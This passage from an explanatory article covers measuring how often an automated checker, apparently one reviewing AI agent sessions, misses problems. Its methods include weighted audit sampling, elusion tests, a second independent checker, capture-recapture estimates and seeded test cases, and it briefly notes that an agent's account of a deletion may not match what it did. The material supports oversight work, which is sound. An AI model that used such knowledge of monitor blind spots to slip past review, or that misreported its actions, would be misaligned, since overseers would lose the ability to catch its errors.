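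Jarmak gives a similar example for testing an automated grader. If 2% of the work is defective, a natural sample of 100 items includes two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling more defects gives a steadier figure, but the results then need reweighting to describe ordinary work.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of being selected depends on how many views it had and on a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant in the formula gives even items with very low scores some chance of being selected. A language model then labels the sample,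 and people check some of its labels.

For three types of violation, sampling with the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. The score affects which items the system selects but not what counts as a violation, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation where the score became much less informative, the confidence interval grew 63% wider, but the average estimate barely changed. Relying too heavily on the score also reduced precision: raising it to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself.

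A human team can't match Pinterest's scale of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 labeled items a day for each type of violation. Dobi and colleagues also warn that when violations are rare, even a few wrong objections can inflate the estimate. In the audit of 300 cases, a reviewer who wrongly objected to 1% of harmless cases would report, on average, about three false problems and 0.6 real ones. A second person should therefore check every problem an audit finds.

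### The test of discarded documents

Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents often finish with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents the software excluded and work out what share is relevant.

A low rate of relevant documents among the discards can make a search sound much better than it is. In the first Enron email search that Grossman and Cormack studied, about 0.3% of the collection was relevant, and the targeted search found 78% of that. The published rates imply that about one discarded document in 1,500 was relevant, so more than 99.9% of the discards were irrelevant. If the search had found nothing, about 99.7% of the discards would still have been irrelevant.

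The team in the 10,000-case example could truthfully report that 99.8% of its unflagged cases are harmless, even though the checker misses a fifth of all problems. To judge the checker, the team has to count how many cases are in the other 0.2% and compare that with the number of problems the checker found.

### A second checker and reports from outside

Reviewers can also run a different checker on the unflagged cases and read the ones it flags. If it flags half of the 20 missed problems and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it will produce about 104 flags, ten of them correct. Reading those cases takes about 17 hours. The same number of randomly chosen cases would contain 0.2 problems on average.

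The findings of two checkers can also be used to estimate the total number of problems, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first checker finds 80 problems, the second finds 50, and 40 problems are found by both. The second has found half of what the first found, so if they work independently it has probably found half of all problems, which makes 100 in total. If the checkers tend to miss the same problems, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With 48 problems in common, the estimate would be 83, and the first checker would appear to have found 96% of all problems instead of 80%.

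The second checker should therefore work as differently as possible from the first. Ghanem recommends conventional tools that apply fixed rules, because they don't share a language model's assumptions. However, these tools catch only the kinds of fault they were written to catch. For example, a program that compares a server's branches before and after each session would detect every deletion, whatever the agent wrote about it, but it couldn't determine whether the user wanted the deletion.

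User reports and incidents can reveal kinds of problem that neither checker was looking for. The team can then find out whether the checker checked the case, whether it raised a flag and whether a reviewer dismissed it. Medical researchers do something similar with cancers that appear after a clear screening result. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a computer aid marked the cancer on 16 of 31 earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal.

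The number of user reports is a poor measure of how much the checker misses. At Pinterest, the share of views that went to violating content was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports. People don't report everything they see, and some users were looking for the violating content. An agent's mistake may also go unreported because nobody notices it.

### Seeded cases

Airport screening software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener reports it. A review team can check its reviewers the same way, using seeded cases whose answers it already knows, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts.

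Seeded cases test both the checker and the reviewer if the team adds them before the checker runs, but only the reviewer if the team adds them to the flagged queue. The team should also seed some harmless cases that look suspicious, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The measured catch rate is imprecise unless there are many seeded cases. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten, the true rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 out of 100, the range is roughly 82% to 95%. A team can accumulate 100 seeded cases over several months. Ghanem suggests tracking the catch rate over time to detect a loss of vigilance.

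Seeded cases can't measure how well the system handles problems that nobody has thought of. Even for known kinds of problems, seeded cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, as the lower miss rate of Anthropic's classifier on artificial cases suggests. Seeding can supplement an audit sample of real unflagged cases but can't replace it, because only real cases can reveal problems nobody expected.

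Seeded cases also make problems more common. Adding ten problems to the 575 flagged cases raises the prevalence only from 14% to 15%, but adding ten to an audit sample of 300 raises it from about 0.2% to 3.4%, or roughly one case in 30. Reviewers may be more alert when problems are that common, so their catch rate would probably be lower in a queue without seeded cases.

Seeding an audit with known problems helps the team check whether reviewers are paying attention. If reviewers read 300 unflagged cases and report no problems, the team can't tell whether there were none or the reviewers had stopped paying attention. If they also caught nine of the ten seeded problems, inattention is a much less likely explanation.
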